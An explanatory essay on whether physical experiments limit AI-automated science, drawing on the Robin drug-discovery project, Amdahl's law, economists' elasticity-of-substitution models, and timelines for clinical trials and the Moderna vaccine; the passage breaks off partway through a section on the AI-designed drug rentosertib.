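# Physical experiments as the limit on automated science

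## What does it mean to say that experiments limit automated science?

Automated science is research in which software, sometimes joined to robots, does work that scientists used to do, such as reading the literature, forming hypotheses, planning experiments and analysing data. Language models have made much of this work fast and cheap, but they have not changed how long a cell takes to divide or how many hours of darkness a telescope gets in a night. The experiment bottleneck is the claim that once reasoning is abundant, physical experiments set the speed of research. The claim concerns natural science and medicine. Mathematics and much of computer science need no physical experiments, which makes them a useful comparison.

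### One project, step by step

Most experimental research is a cycle in which someone forms a hypothesis, designs a test, makes the sample, measures it, analyses the data and decides what to do next. FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, has published an unusually clear example of a machine doing part of this work. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang et al., 2025) describes using a system of language-model agents to look for a drug for dry age-related macular degeneration, the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries.

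Starting from the name of the disease, Robin searched 151 papers, listed ten mechanisms that might cause the damage, and ranked them by having a language model compare them in pairs. The top hypothesis was that a drug might slow the disease by making a layer of cells behind the retina engulf more of the debris from the light-sensing cells. To design the experiment, Robin reviewed about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs, and outlined a test on cultured cells. It did nearly all of this without human help, though people picked the five drugs to try from the top of its ranking.

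Then the work moved to a wet lab, a laboratory that handles physical chemicals, cells or organisms. Researchers put ten thousand cells in each well of a plastic plate, waited for them to cover the bottom, and left them for another seven days to mature. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of photoreceptors, but the team used fluorescent beads because they had them on hand. After more than a week of growing the cells, the test took an afternoon: an hour with the drug, three hours with the beads, ten minutes to detach the cells, and a pass through a flow cytometer, which reads the fluorescence of cells one at a time.

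The data went back to the computer, where an agent called Finch wrote the analysis code and found that one of the five drugs, Y-27632, had worked. Robin then suggested sequencing the RNA of cells treated with it to see which genes had changed in activity. Robin also produced a second list of drugs. Researchers tested ten of them, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

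In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) report that Robin supplied the hypotheses, the choice of experiments and the analysis, while people carried out the physical work. Ghareeb and colleagues concede, however, that Robin does not write protocols precise enough to execute, and that Finch relies heavily on prompts from specialists. Finch also estimated ripasudil's effect at 7.5 times the control, while a human analysis gave 1.75 times. Both found an increase, but a difference that large is a reason not to consider the analysis step solved. Ripasudil is also not yet a treatment for the disease. The researchers acknowledge in Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026) that drugs found this way still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, which take far longer than a week.

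### Latency, throughput and rounds

A laboratory can be slow in several ways, and arguments about automated science go wrong when people confuse them. Latency is the time from starting an experiment to having its result. Throughput is the number of experiments completed per unit of time. A round is one pass of designing, running and analysing a batch of experiments, and researchers need its results before they begin the next round.

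In the Robin project, the latency was more than a week of cell culture plus an afternoon of testing. Adding plates would have raised the throughput, but the cells would have taken just as long to mature. The team ran three experiments, but the longest chain of dependent experiments had only two rounds, because the RNA sequencing and the second set of drugs both depended on the first result but not on each other.

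A much larger project shows that running many experiments at once doesn't guarantee fast progress. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports connecting GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory, a robotic facility that customers operate remotely through software, run by the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to find a cheaper recipe for making protein with machinery extracted from cells, rather than in living cells. The robots ran more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds, or about 6,000 a round, and a reaction of this kind gives its result the same day. Yet once the model had the relevant paper and tools, it needed three rounds and two months, or about twenty days a round, to beat the best earlier cost by 40%. The chemistry can account for only a small part of that time. Designing batches, preparing plates and fixing protocols also take time, and OpenAI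 notes that the work still needed people to improve protocols and handle reagents. The result also covers only one protein.

So the experiment time that matters runs from a finished design to usable data, queues and preparation included. With that understood, a simple identity gives the length of a project:

Project time = number of rounds × (thinking time + experiment time)

Take a project of ten rounds, each with 3 days of thinking and 14 days of cell culture. It lasts 170 days. Make the thinking instant and it lasts 140, a speed-up of only 1.2. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took. Changes to the other terms do more:

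| Change | Calculation | Days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × (3 + 14) | 170 | 1.0 |
| Instant thinking | 10 × (0 + 14) | 140 | 1.2 |
| Culture time halved | 10 × (3 + 7) | 100 | 1.7 |
| Rounds halved | 5 × (3 + 14) | 85 | 2.0 |
| Instant thinking and rounds halved | 5 × (0 + 14) | 70 | 2.4 |

The time saved depends heavily on how each round is split between thinking and experiment. If each round instead had 14 days of thinking and 3 of experiment, instant thinking would cut the same 170 days to 30. The identity assumes that rounds are equally long and run one after another, which is only approximately true of real projects. Throughput does not appear in the identity but affects the total indirectly. More equipment can reduce experiment time by shortening queues, and larger batches can reduce the number of rounds by testing at once what a small laboratory would test in sequence.

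### Why the limits might hold, and for how long

This arithmetic doesn't explain why a cleverer researcher would struggle to shorten experiments or reduce the number of rounds. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and has worked as a biologist, offers some reasons in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed, and asks what would limit them. He uses the economic idea of complements, where more of one input helps little without more of another. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. He lists five things that limit intelligence or complement it.

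- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals run at their own pace, as do hardware and people, and many experiments have to build on the one before.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
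- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, and even a very powerful AI could in general predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- Constraints from humans. These include the legal requirements on clinical trials, people's reluctance to change their habits, and the conduct of governments.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information costs a minimum of energy.

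Two of these correspond directly to terms in the identity. The pace of the outside world sets a minimum time for each experiment and, because some experiments must follow others, a minimum number of rounds. Trial rules lengthen some experiments further. Amodei reasons similarly about biology. He says experiments have a latency, and researchers must repeat them some "irreducible" number of times to learn what they cannot deduce, though many lines of work can proceed in parallel.

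He uses the list to reject two extreme views. The first is that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days. He answers that building hardware and running biological experiments take time no matter who is in charge. The second is that data and social factors limit progress so much that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He finds this equally implausible, since he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very able people would solve much faster. He thinks the limits constrain intelligence heavily at first, but that it then "increasingly routes around" them, except for the physical laws, which are absolute. For example, it might devise a cell culture that answers a question that used to need live animals, build the instrument that collects the missing data, or improve the way clinical trials work.

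This picture is reasonable, but it doesn't include a timescale. Amodei calls the list a guess and says the key question is how fast the routing around happens and in what order. Some readers thought he had overestimated the limits. In reply to his essay, one commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted that anyone could be confident there was no way to speed up or circumvent most of these bottlenecks, given more intellectual labour than civilisation has yet spent on any topic. Another suggested that human-like robots alone could make experiments at least ten times faster. The Robin project is a fair test of the second suggestion, and the result counts against it. Faster pipetting would have shortened one afternoon, but most of the wait was a week in which nobody had anything to do. To shorten that week, someone would have to find a different assay, which is closer to what Amodei means by routing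 around.

### The scarcity inversion

Nathan DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, considers the problem from the perspective of the institutions that own the instruments in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*. His premise, adopted in October 2026, is that AI comes to outperform scientists in almost all the work they do at a computer, while taking less time and costing less. He makes no claim about whether or when this will happen. Under this premise, another hypothesis or analysis costs little compared with the experiment needed to test it. He calls this change in relative scarcity the scarcity inversion. In his account, the things that stay scarce are the selection of questions worth asking, access to the physical world, the validation of claims, and institutions that can authorise a decision and answer for it.

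He illustrates this with an imagined search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. Agents propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations cut them to forty. The programme chooses six to synthesise, but the instrument schedule has room for only two. It would still have room for only two if the agents had proposed a million compositions.

DeBardeleben raises the obvious objection himself: capable agents should make selection and validation cheaper as well, because both involve reasoning. He replies that a limit remains wherever a task depends on something inference cannot supply. A model cannot consult a measurement that nobody has made, and public authority has to come from an institution. The reply works for physical access and for authority. It works less well for selection, since deciding which two of the forty materials would be most informative is largely a matter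 of reasoning, and a system that did it superbly would get far more out of the same two slots. Physical access is the hard core of his case. (His conclusion also happens to favour national laboratories, which own scarce facilities, though the argument does not depend on that.)

His contrast case is mathematics, where the whole loop can run inside a computer. His most concrete example is the degree–diameter problem, which is to find the most points a network can have when each point is joined by lines to at most a given number of others (the degree) and any two points are at most a given number of steps apart (the diameter). Mathematicians know the exact answer for only a few combinations of degree and diameter, so they compete to build larger examples. For degree 3 and diameter 8, *Largest Known (Degree, Diameter)-Graphs*, a set of record pages at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia,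 lists a network of 360 points, against a theoretical ceiling of 766. A computer can check any such claim exactly by counting the lines at each point and the steps between points.

The table of records covers 126 combinations of degree and diameter. DeBardeleben counts 192 record replacements in 2026 up to 7 October. They affected 80 of the combinations, so each of those records was replaced more than twice on average in about nine months. He warns that older updates are incompletely documented and that the count does not prove AI caused the burst. At least some of the records did involve AI. Mizuno (2026), in *New lower bounds for the degree/diameter problem*, built new networks with a construction found in conversation with a language model. In a field like this, "experiment time" is the time a computer takes to check a candidate, and faster thinking shortens nearly the whole project.

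A backlog forms even in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 open problems. Many of the proofs have versions that a program can verify, and the rest may contain errors. DeBardeleben concludes that formalising, reviewing and correcting such results becomes the limiting work. This limit is milder than fully booked instruments, because much of the checking is reasoning, which machines can also take over.

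### Four answers

How much the experiment bottleneck matters depends on which terms of the identity can change. On the pessimistic view, experiments cap progress because neither the number of rounds nor the experiment time falls by much. Abundant reasoning then yields a modest gain, like the 1.2 above, and further reasoning adds nothing.

Another answer is that with better inference, fewer experiments are needed. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues along these lines that even where physical experiments remain the slowest step, AI can reconcile past results with competing hypotheses on a scale no individual could match, and so improve the design of the next experiment.

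Others hold that more experimental capacity can be bought. With more robots, instruments and laboratories, queues would be shorter, and experiments now done over several rounds could be run in one large batch.

The most radical answer is that an intelligent enough mind needs very little data. It would use existing observations, and perhaps a handful of new ones, to settle questions that take human scientists decades of trial and error.

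## How much can faster thinking speed up research if experiments do not?

Instant thinking shortened the ten-round project above by a factor of only 1.2, because thinking took 3 of every 17 days. Amdahl's law generalizes this calculation to any project. Economists have built less rigid models, in which a laboratory that saves money on thinking can spend it on experiments. These models allow larger gains, whose size depends on how well reasoning can substitute for experiments.

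### Amdahl's law

Let f be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and let S be the factor by which machines speed up the thinking. If the project originally took one unit of time, thinking now takes f/S and the experiments still take 1 − f. So:

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

As S grows, f/S shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). Faster thinking cannot get past that ceiling.

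| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (the ten-round project) | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Unless thinking takes up nearly all of a project's time, most of the gain from faster thinking comes early. In a project that is half thinking, making the thinking ten times faster gives an overall speed-up of 1.8, and the next tenfold improvement adds less than 0.2. By then experiments take up almost all the remaining time, so shortening them helps more. With thinking ten times faster, halving the experiment time would raise the speed-up from 1.8 to 3.3.

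The law treats a project as a fixed list of steps. It does not account for a laboratory changing its spending or choosing different experiments when thinking becomes faster.

### What changes when money can move

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, allows for the change in spending. He treats research on some outcome, such as survival with a particular heart disease, as a large set of tasks. Machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, do a share γ of the tasks, and people do the rest.

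A second quantity, C, is the machines' cost advantage, which is how many times as much of a task a dollar buys from a machine as from a person. If an AI analyses a hundred datasets for what a person would charge to analyse one, C is 100 for that task.

The third quantity, θ, measures how badly a weak task holds back the others. Jones makes the rate of progress proportional to a generalised mean of the outputs of all the tasks:

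Progress ∝ (average of outputᶿ)^(1/θ)

When θ is 1, this is the ordinary average. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which depends more on low values. As θ goes to −∞, it approaches the smallest value. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and one becomes infinitely productive. The ordinary average becomes infinite, the harmonic mean rises only to 2, and the minimum stays at 1. Jones assumes that θ is negative, which makes every task essential.

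Now give the laboratory a fixed budget and let it spend the money however it likes. Set the cost of a unit of human work at 1, so that a unit of machine work costs 1/C. The best plan spends on each task in proportion to its unit cost raised to the power a, where a = θ/(θ − 1). For negative θ, a lies between 0 and 1. So as machines make a task cheaper, the laboratory spends a smaller share of its budget on it and moves the money to the tasks that are still expensive. Putting this plan back into the formula for progress gives Jones's Proposition 1, in which progress is proportional to the budget divided by

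[γC^(−a) + (1 − γ)]^(1/a)

If people did everything, γ would be 0 and this expression would equal 1. The speed-up over all-human research is therefore

Speed-up = [γC^(−a) + (1 − γ)]^(−1/a)

As θ goes to −∞, a goes to 1 and the formula becomes 1/((1 − γ) + γ/C), which is Amdahl's law with γ in place of f and C in place of S. At θ = −1, a is one half, and the speed-up is 1/((1 − γ) + γ/√C)².

| Share of tasks done by machines | Bottleneck | C = 10 | C = 100 | Ceiling |
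|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | θ → −∞ (Amdahl) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 50% | θ = −1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 90% | θ → −∞ (Amdahl) | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 90% | θ = −1 | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |

The ceilings of 4 and 100 are the squares of Amdahl's 2 and 10. When machines do half the tasks for almost nothing, the whole budget goes to the other half, which doubles the output of those tasks. Under Amdahl's law, that doubling is the entire gain. At θ = −1, the abundant machine output also partly makes up for the scarce output of the other tasks, which doubles progress again.

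Jones describes Amdahl's law as the case θ = −1, because a computer's overall speed is a harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. This holds if the resources devoted to each task are fixed. If resources can move between tasks, Amdahl's formula requires θ → −∞.

### Jones's own numbers

Laboratories already use machines, so Jones starts his calculations from present budgets rather than from all-human research. Labour accounts for about two-thirds of R&D spending in the United States and other rich countries, and everything else for the remaining third. At θ = −1, making machines infinitely productive at every task they now do would multiply the rate of progress by 2.25. But much of that third pays for buildings, materials and instruments, which AI cannot replace. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, infinite intelligence would multiply the rate of progress by only 1.44.

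The gains grow quickly when machines also take over work that people do now. The ceiling would be 4 if they took over a quarter of researchers' tasks and 225 if they took over 90%. These ceilings assume that every research machine, including telescopes and centrifuges, becomes infinitely productive, so a real laboratory would fall well short of them.

Jones calls AI "transformative" if it speeds up progress at least tenfold. To do that, even very clever machines would have to take over about half of researchers' present tasks. The more tasks they took over beyond that, the less productive they would need to be. If they took over 60% of the tasks, they would need to be about 100 times as productive as they are now, and if they took over 80%, only about 10 times. In his view, a datacentre full of geniuses would not be transformative if more than half of the human tasks in a field had to happen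 outside a computer.

So he expects AI to speed up some fields much more than others. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of cognitive tasks, so superintelligence could multiply progress there enormously. Experiments make up a large share of the work in drug development and particle physics, so the acceleration there might be modest. This is plausible, but he gives no measurements of how the work in a laboratory science divides between cognitive and experimental tasks. His closest evidence is PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems tried to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, which its designers had divided into 8,316 small tasks. The best system managed 21% of them.

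These are also only the initial gains, and they fade in fields where each advance makes the next one harder. Even so, a modest speedup can matter a great deal over time. Jones calculates that if AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

### When the supply of experiments is fixed

The most questionable assumption in this model is that money can always buy more of whatever is scarce. Jones takes prices as given because R&D makes up only about 3% of the economy. That is reasonable for electricity or office space, but less so for beam time at a particle accelerator, where more demand would mostly lengthen the queue.

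The model also counts output per unit of time, so it captures throughput but not latency, the time each round of experiments takes. In Jones's terms, a laboratory that grows a thousand plates of retinal cells instead of ten has raised its experimental output a hundredfold, even though the next round starts no sooner. The more a field depends on long chains of experiments, the more the model overstates how much extra funding can speed it up.

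At the other extreme, the number of experiments per year, E, does not change at all while the amount of reasoning, T, grows. If reasoning has weight γ, then

Progress = [γTᶿ + (1 − γ)Eᶿ]^(1/θ)

Economists usually describe such a formula by its elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − θ), which is a number for how easily one input replaces another. So θ = −1 means an elasticity of one half. Here is how much faster progress becomes when reasoning and experiments have equal weight, both start at 1, and only reasoning grows:

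| Elasticity σ | 100 times more reasoning | 10,000 times more | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

If the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input caps the rate of progress. At 1 or above, there is no cap, and enough reasoning can produce any rate of progress from the same experiments. But in the row for 0.9, the cap is so high that a laboratory would hardly notice it, so how far the elasticity falls below 1 matters as much as whether it does.

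When there is a ceiling, it is proportional to E, so doubling the number of experiments doubles it. If the laboratory can move money between tasks, the ceiling rises by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), because the laboratory can spend that many times as much on the remaining tasks once the others cost nothing. The ceiling then goes from 2 to 4 when machines do half the tasks, and from 10 to 100 when they do 90%.

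An elasticity above 1 implies that reasoning would yield progress even without experiments. This is implausible for an empirical science over the long run, though old data might keep such a field going for a while. The elasticity may also vary, although the formula assumes it is constant. For example, if nine in ten experiments were badly chosen, good reasoning might easily replace those nine but be unable to replace the tenth. Such a field would seem to have no bottleneck for years before the experiments it still needed began to limit its progress.

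### Stages that multiply

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, take a more hopeful view of how the parts of research combine. They divide it into four stages: generating a question, generating an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. In their running example, a team wants a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein. The team identifies a family of molecules that might contain one in the idea stage, picks candidates in the design stage, and measures whether they bind in the testing stage.

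Scientific productivity equals the productivities of the four stages multiplied together, so a tenfold improvement in design raises the total tenfold even if testing does not improve. This corresponds to an elasticity of 1, which means that research with no testing achieves nothing, but slow testing does not cap the gains from better design.

These economists are optimistic because they think of AI mainly as an aid to search. Just 300 ideas can be combined in more than 10⁹⁰ ways, and people can examine only a tiny fraction of them. AI can help choose better candidates to test. Suppose one in a hundred of the molecules a laboratory tests binds to the protein, and better design raises that to one in ten. The laboratory then finds ten times as many binders with the same equipment and number of tests.

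But a success rate cannot exceed 100%, so in this example the gain stops at a hundredfold. Their mathematics contains a similar limit. In the idea stage, the chance of finding a usable idea is 1 − e^(−x), where x grows with the quality of the search and the stock of existing ideas. They approximate this as x, which is accurate when x is small. At x = 0.1 the true chance is 0.095, but at x = 2 it is 0.86. The simple product describes the first gains from AI better than the gains from extremely capable AI.

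Agrawal and colleagues also warn that experiments and clinical trials may keep overall gains small for a long time, which fits an elasticity below 1 better than the product in their equation. They assume that human judgement will remain necessary for roughly the next ten years, especially where data are sparse. That assumption looks fragile given how quickly AI has improved, but the argument about testing does not depend on it.

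### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists have applied the same reasoning to economic growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Chad Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat the tasks in an economy as "weak links", meaning that the scarcest ones limit total output. At the elasticity of substitution they use between tasks, 0.3, output would rise by only 18% if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would rise by 50%. Benjamin Jones gets a gain of 125% from the same share and an elasticity of 0.5 because he lets money move to the remaining tasks, while Chad Jones and Tonetti do not.

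They also simulate growth over time, with automation and the production of ideas speeding each other up. In the March 2026 version, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a July 2026 blog post, the latest version lowers the elasticity to 0.2, and growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario.

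The numbers are unsettled, and in January the estimated gain by 2060 was 19%, not 13%. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks machines have taken over by querying ChatGPT, which they called the key "weak link" in their early results. Their model also doesn't represent laboratories separately, since research in it uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy. But it shows that feedback and bottlenecks can coexist, which is relevant to the question of experiments. In the model, growth can eventually explode, but only after machines have taken over nearly all essential tasks, and until then it accelerates slowly.

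### How strong is the bottleneck in practice?

All of these results depend on an elasticity of substitution, and none of the three models bases it on measurements of how well reasoning can substitute for physical experiments.

Benjamin Jones relies on his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that θ was negative in every field, with a median of about −1. This is evidence of bottlenecks in research, but they inferred θ from differences in the people who did the work, not in the machines. Their estimates therefore reflect how much a weak colleague holds back a strong one, which may be a poor guide to how much a slow assay holds back a fast computer.

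The uncertainty about θ matters more as machines improve. The predicted speed-ups are similar for a good research assistant but very different for a superintelligence. Suppose machines do 90% of the tasks and money can move between tasks. The maximum speed-up is then 1,000-fold if θ is −0.5 and about 22-fold if θ is −3. If the machines have a cost advantage of only 100, the speed-ups are 39-fold and 15-fold.

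Jones supports a low elasticity with historical examples. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, a task that once took enormous effort, but he thinks it has not made drug design as a whole very much faster. These examples count against an elasticity well above 1, because huge gains at an important task should then have produced huge gains overall, but they do not show whether the value is closer to 0.3 or 0.7.

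Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% in the dot-com years to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it. The same test applies to research budgets. If machines do half the tasks in a field with a 100-fold cost advantage, then at θ = −1 about 9% of the budget should go to those tasks and the rest to laboratory experiments and other human work. If the share spent on machine reasoning rose as its price fell, that would suggest reasoning was replacing experiments.

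Jones proposes a direct measurement, in which researchers deliberately vary the inputs to individual research tasks and record how the results change. In a laboratory science, that could mean giving some teams better analysis and others more bench time, then comparing their progress.

### Can research get round its bottlenecks?

Critics of these models mostly object that the bottlenecks will shift. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey points out that Jones and Tonetti assume a single stock of ideas that raises productivity across all tasks according to a fixed rule. He argues that in reality people would have intense incentives to aim innovation at whichever tasks were the bottlenecks.

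Coey expects the economy to keep growing mainly by moving machines into new tasks, and history partly supports him. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth since then. But people had an incentive to remove bottlenecks throughout that period, and average incomes still grew by only about 2% a year. For growth to be much faster now, AI would have to make bottlenecks easier to remove than they used to be. That may well happen, but Coey supports it with arguments and anecdotes rather than measurements.

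A related objection is that the list of tasks is not fixed, since people now do many things that nobody did in 1950. Jones and Tonetti reply that most such changes are new procedures for old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. This reply fits laboratory work quite well. Finding out whether a compound damages the liver is an old task, and using cultured cells instead of live animals is a new procedure for it. In the model, this counts as higher productivity at the slow task, so a better assay eases the bottleneck without contradicting the theory. However, the model does not predict how often such assays will be developed.

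New tools can also create new work. Benjamin Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's point that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics, but people still do a high share of the important ones.

Bayesian Investor argues instead that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. The post predicts that robots will match people at general physical work by about 2030. This is a serious objection to forecasts in which slow-improving human labour holds back growth, but a weaker one for experimental science, because a robot has to wait for cells to mature just as a technician does. The elasticity matters just as much in that case, but the scarce input is no longer human labour. The post also predicts that weak links will remain after 2030, and gives energy as an example.

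Elasticities of substitution should rise with the time horizon. A laboratory whose only microscope is fully booked can do little about it this month, but within a few years it can buy another or find a method that does not need one. Jones and Tonetti accept a version of this argument, in which the elasticity between capital and labour is higher when machines can take over new tasks than when the set of automated tasks is fixed. But they say published estimates of the higher elasticity still mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. With experiments in fixed supply and equal weights, that range implies that the maximum speed-up in research could be anywhere from 1.3 to 5 times. Those estimates also describe capital and labour in general, so the long-run elasticity between reasoning and experiments could lie outside the range.

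The objection that does most damage to Amdahl's law is that better thinking is not just faster thinking. Coey suggests that AI could help scientists direct their efforts and explore hypotheses more efficiently, which would change numbers that the models treat as constants. Amdahl's law can accommodate this with one extra term. If better choices divide the amount of experimental work by q, then

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f)/q + f/S)

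and the ceiling rises from 1/(1 − f) to q/(1 − f). For the ten-round project, a q of 2 gives the same 2.4 as halving the rounds did earlier. A tenfold speed-up would require a q of about 8, which means learning in little more than one round what used to take ten.

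## Which experiments cannot be hurried?

Choosing experiments better can reduce the number of rounds, but each remaining round still takes as long as its slowest step, which may take minutes or decades. Whether AI can shorten that step depends on what causes the delay. Some delays are natural, such as the time a cell takes to grow or a disease takes to progress. Others come from people and institutions, including approvals, recruitment, shipping and queues.

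### Where the time goes

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, McCarty notes that the bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, and a human cell about once a day. Yet cloning a piece of DNA, which involves copying it and inserting it into living cells, can take a week because it has several steps, each lasting from a few hours to a day.

Some psychology is much faster. Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *AUTO-PSYCH*, built a system of AI agents to study which sequences of coin flips look random to people. The agents designed the experiments, recruited participants online and analysed the answers. Collecting data from 40 people took 25 to 48 minutes. The university had approved the research in advance, and a commercial platform supplied the participants. Without such arrangements, getting from a hypothesis to a publication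 can take years because people are involved at every step, according to Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) in *Toward an automated science of the mind*. So nearly all the delay in this kind of psychology is organisational. But following people's memories from age 60 to age 80 would still take 20 years.

Drug trials are among the slowest experiments. Phase 1 tests a drug's safety in a small group, Phase 2 checks for signs that it works, and Phase 3 is meant to establish its benefit in a larger group. The typical trial lengths below come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

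| Experiment or process | Typical time | What nature fixes | What organisation adds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* division | 20 minutes | Cell growth | Little | McCarty |
| Online psychology experiment | 25–48 minutes | Time to do the task | Recruitment, ethics approval | Prystawski and colleagues |
| Human cell division | About a day | Cell growth | Little | McCarty |
| One step of a chemical synthesis | Hours to days | Reaction time | Ordering, purification, queues | Rule of thumb |
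| Mouse generation | About 10 weeks | Pregnancy, growth to maturity | Approval, cage space | Textbook figure |
| 1,000 battery cycles | About 3 months at 2 hours a cycle | Charging and discharging | Queues for test equipment | Arithmetic |
| Mouse lifespan | 2–3 years | Ageing | Funding, cage space | Textbook figure |
| Phase 1 trial | Several months | The body's response to the drug | Approval, recruitment | FDA |
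| Phase 2 trial | Several months to 2 years | Response of the disease | Recruitment, setting up hospitals | FDA |
| Phase 3 trial | 1–4 years | Course of the disease | Recruitment, analysis | FDA |
| Long-term outcome study | Up to decades | Course of the disease | Funding, keeping in touch with patients | Amodei |

The health economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated in 2016 that a new drug took about 97 months on average from its first human trial to US approval. Phase 2 began 20 months after Phase 1 did, Phase 3 began 30 months after that, and companies applied for approval 31 months later. The FDA's review took the remaining 16 months. Only the review is purely administrative, but the earlier stages also involve a lot of organisation.

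Much of the delay before trials is organisational too. Blekhman says in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that a grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, if it comes at all, and that ethical approvals and agreements to share data or materials often take many months. These waits add to the time mice need to breed and age.

Blekhman describes a startup, Capable, that claims to go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. The company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept vets on standby. He takes this as evidence that the speed came from the laboratory rather than the AI. The example also suggests that much of the usual delay was avoidable, at least for effects that appear within a day.

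### A vaccine designed in two days

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is the best-known example of fast design followed by slow testing. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the vaccine's sequence within two days.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Manufacture and preparation for the first injection | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
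| Human testing before Phase 3 | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Phase 3, up to the first result | 27 July–16 November | 112 |
| Further data and US emergency authorisation | 16 November–18 December | 32 |

Instant design would have saved two days out of 342. The design took only two days because researchers had already learned, from years of experiments with related coronaviruses, how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape.

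Phase 3 enrolled about 30,000 people. They received two injections four weeks apart, and the main analysis counted only illnesses that began at least two weeks after the second, so nobody could contribute to the result in their first six weeks. Researchers then had to wait for people to catch the virus, which would have taken longer in a smaller epidemic. By the first analysis, 95 had fallen ill, 90 of them after receiving the placebo.

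Amodei says COVID vaccines of this type took nine months to approve, which matches the time from Moderna's first injection to its authorisation. He argues two months would have been enough. But even if Phase 3 had started on the day of the first injection, the six-week minimum would have left less than three weeks to count cases. The FDA also wanted a median of two months of safety data after the second dose, which would have taken three months even with instant recruitment. A two-month approval would have needed different evidence, such as antibody levels, or a greater tolerance of risk.

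### A drug designed by AI

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI identified its target, the protein TNIK, and helped design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months, though the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that this figure comes from the industry itself. The company's own account, *AI Meets IPF*, gives the industry average for reaching a candidate as 2.5 to 4 years, and says rentosertib took 30 months from the start of the project to human testing.

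After safety tests in healthy people, 71 patients in China joined a Phase 2a trial, which tested for safety and possible benefit. They were randomly assigned to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval, 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the 17 who took the placebo (−116.1 to 75.6).

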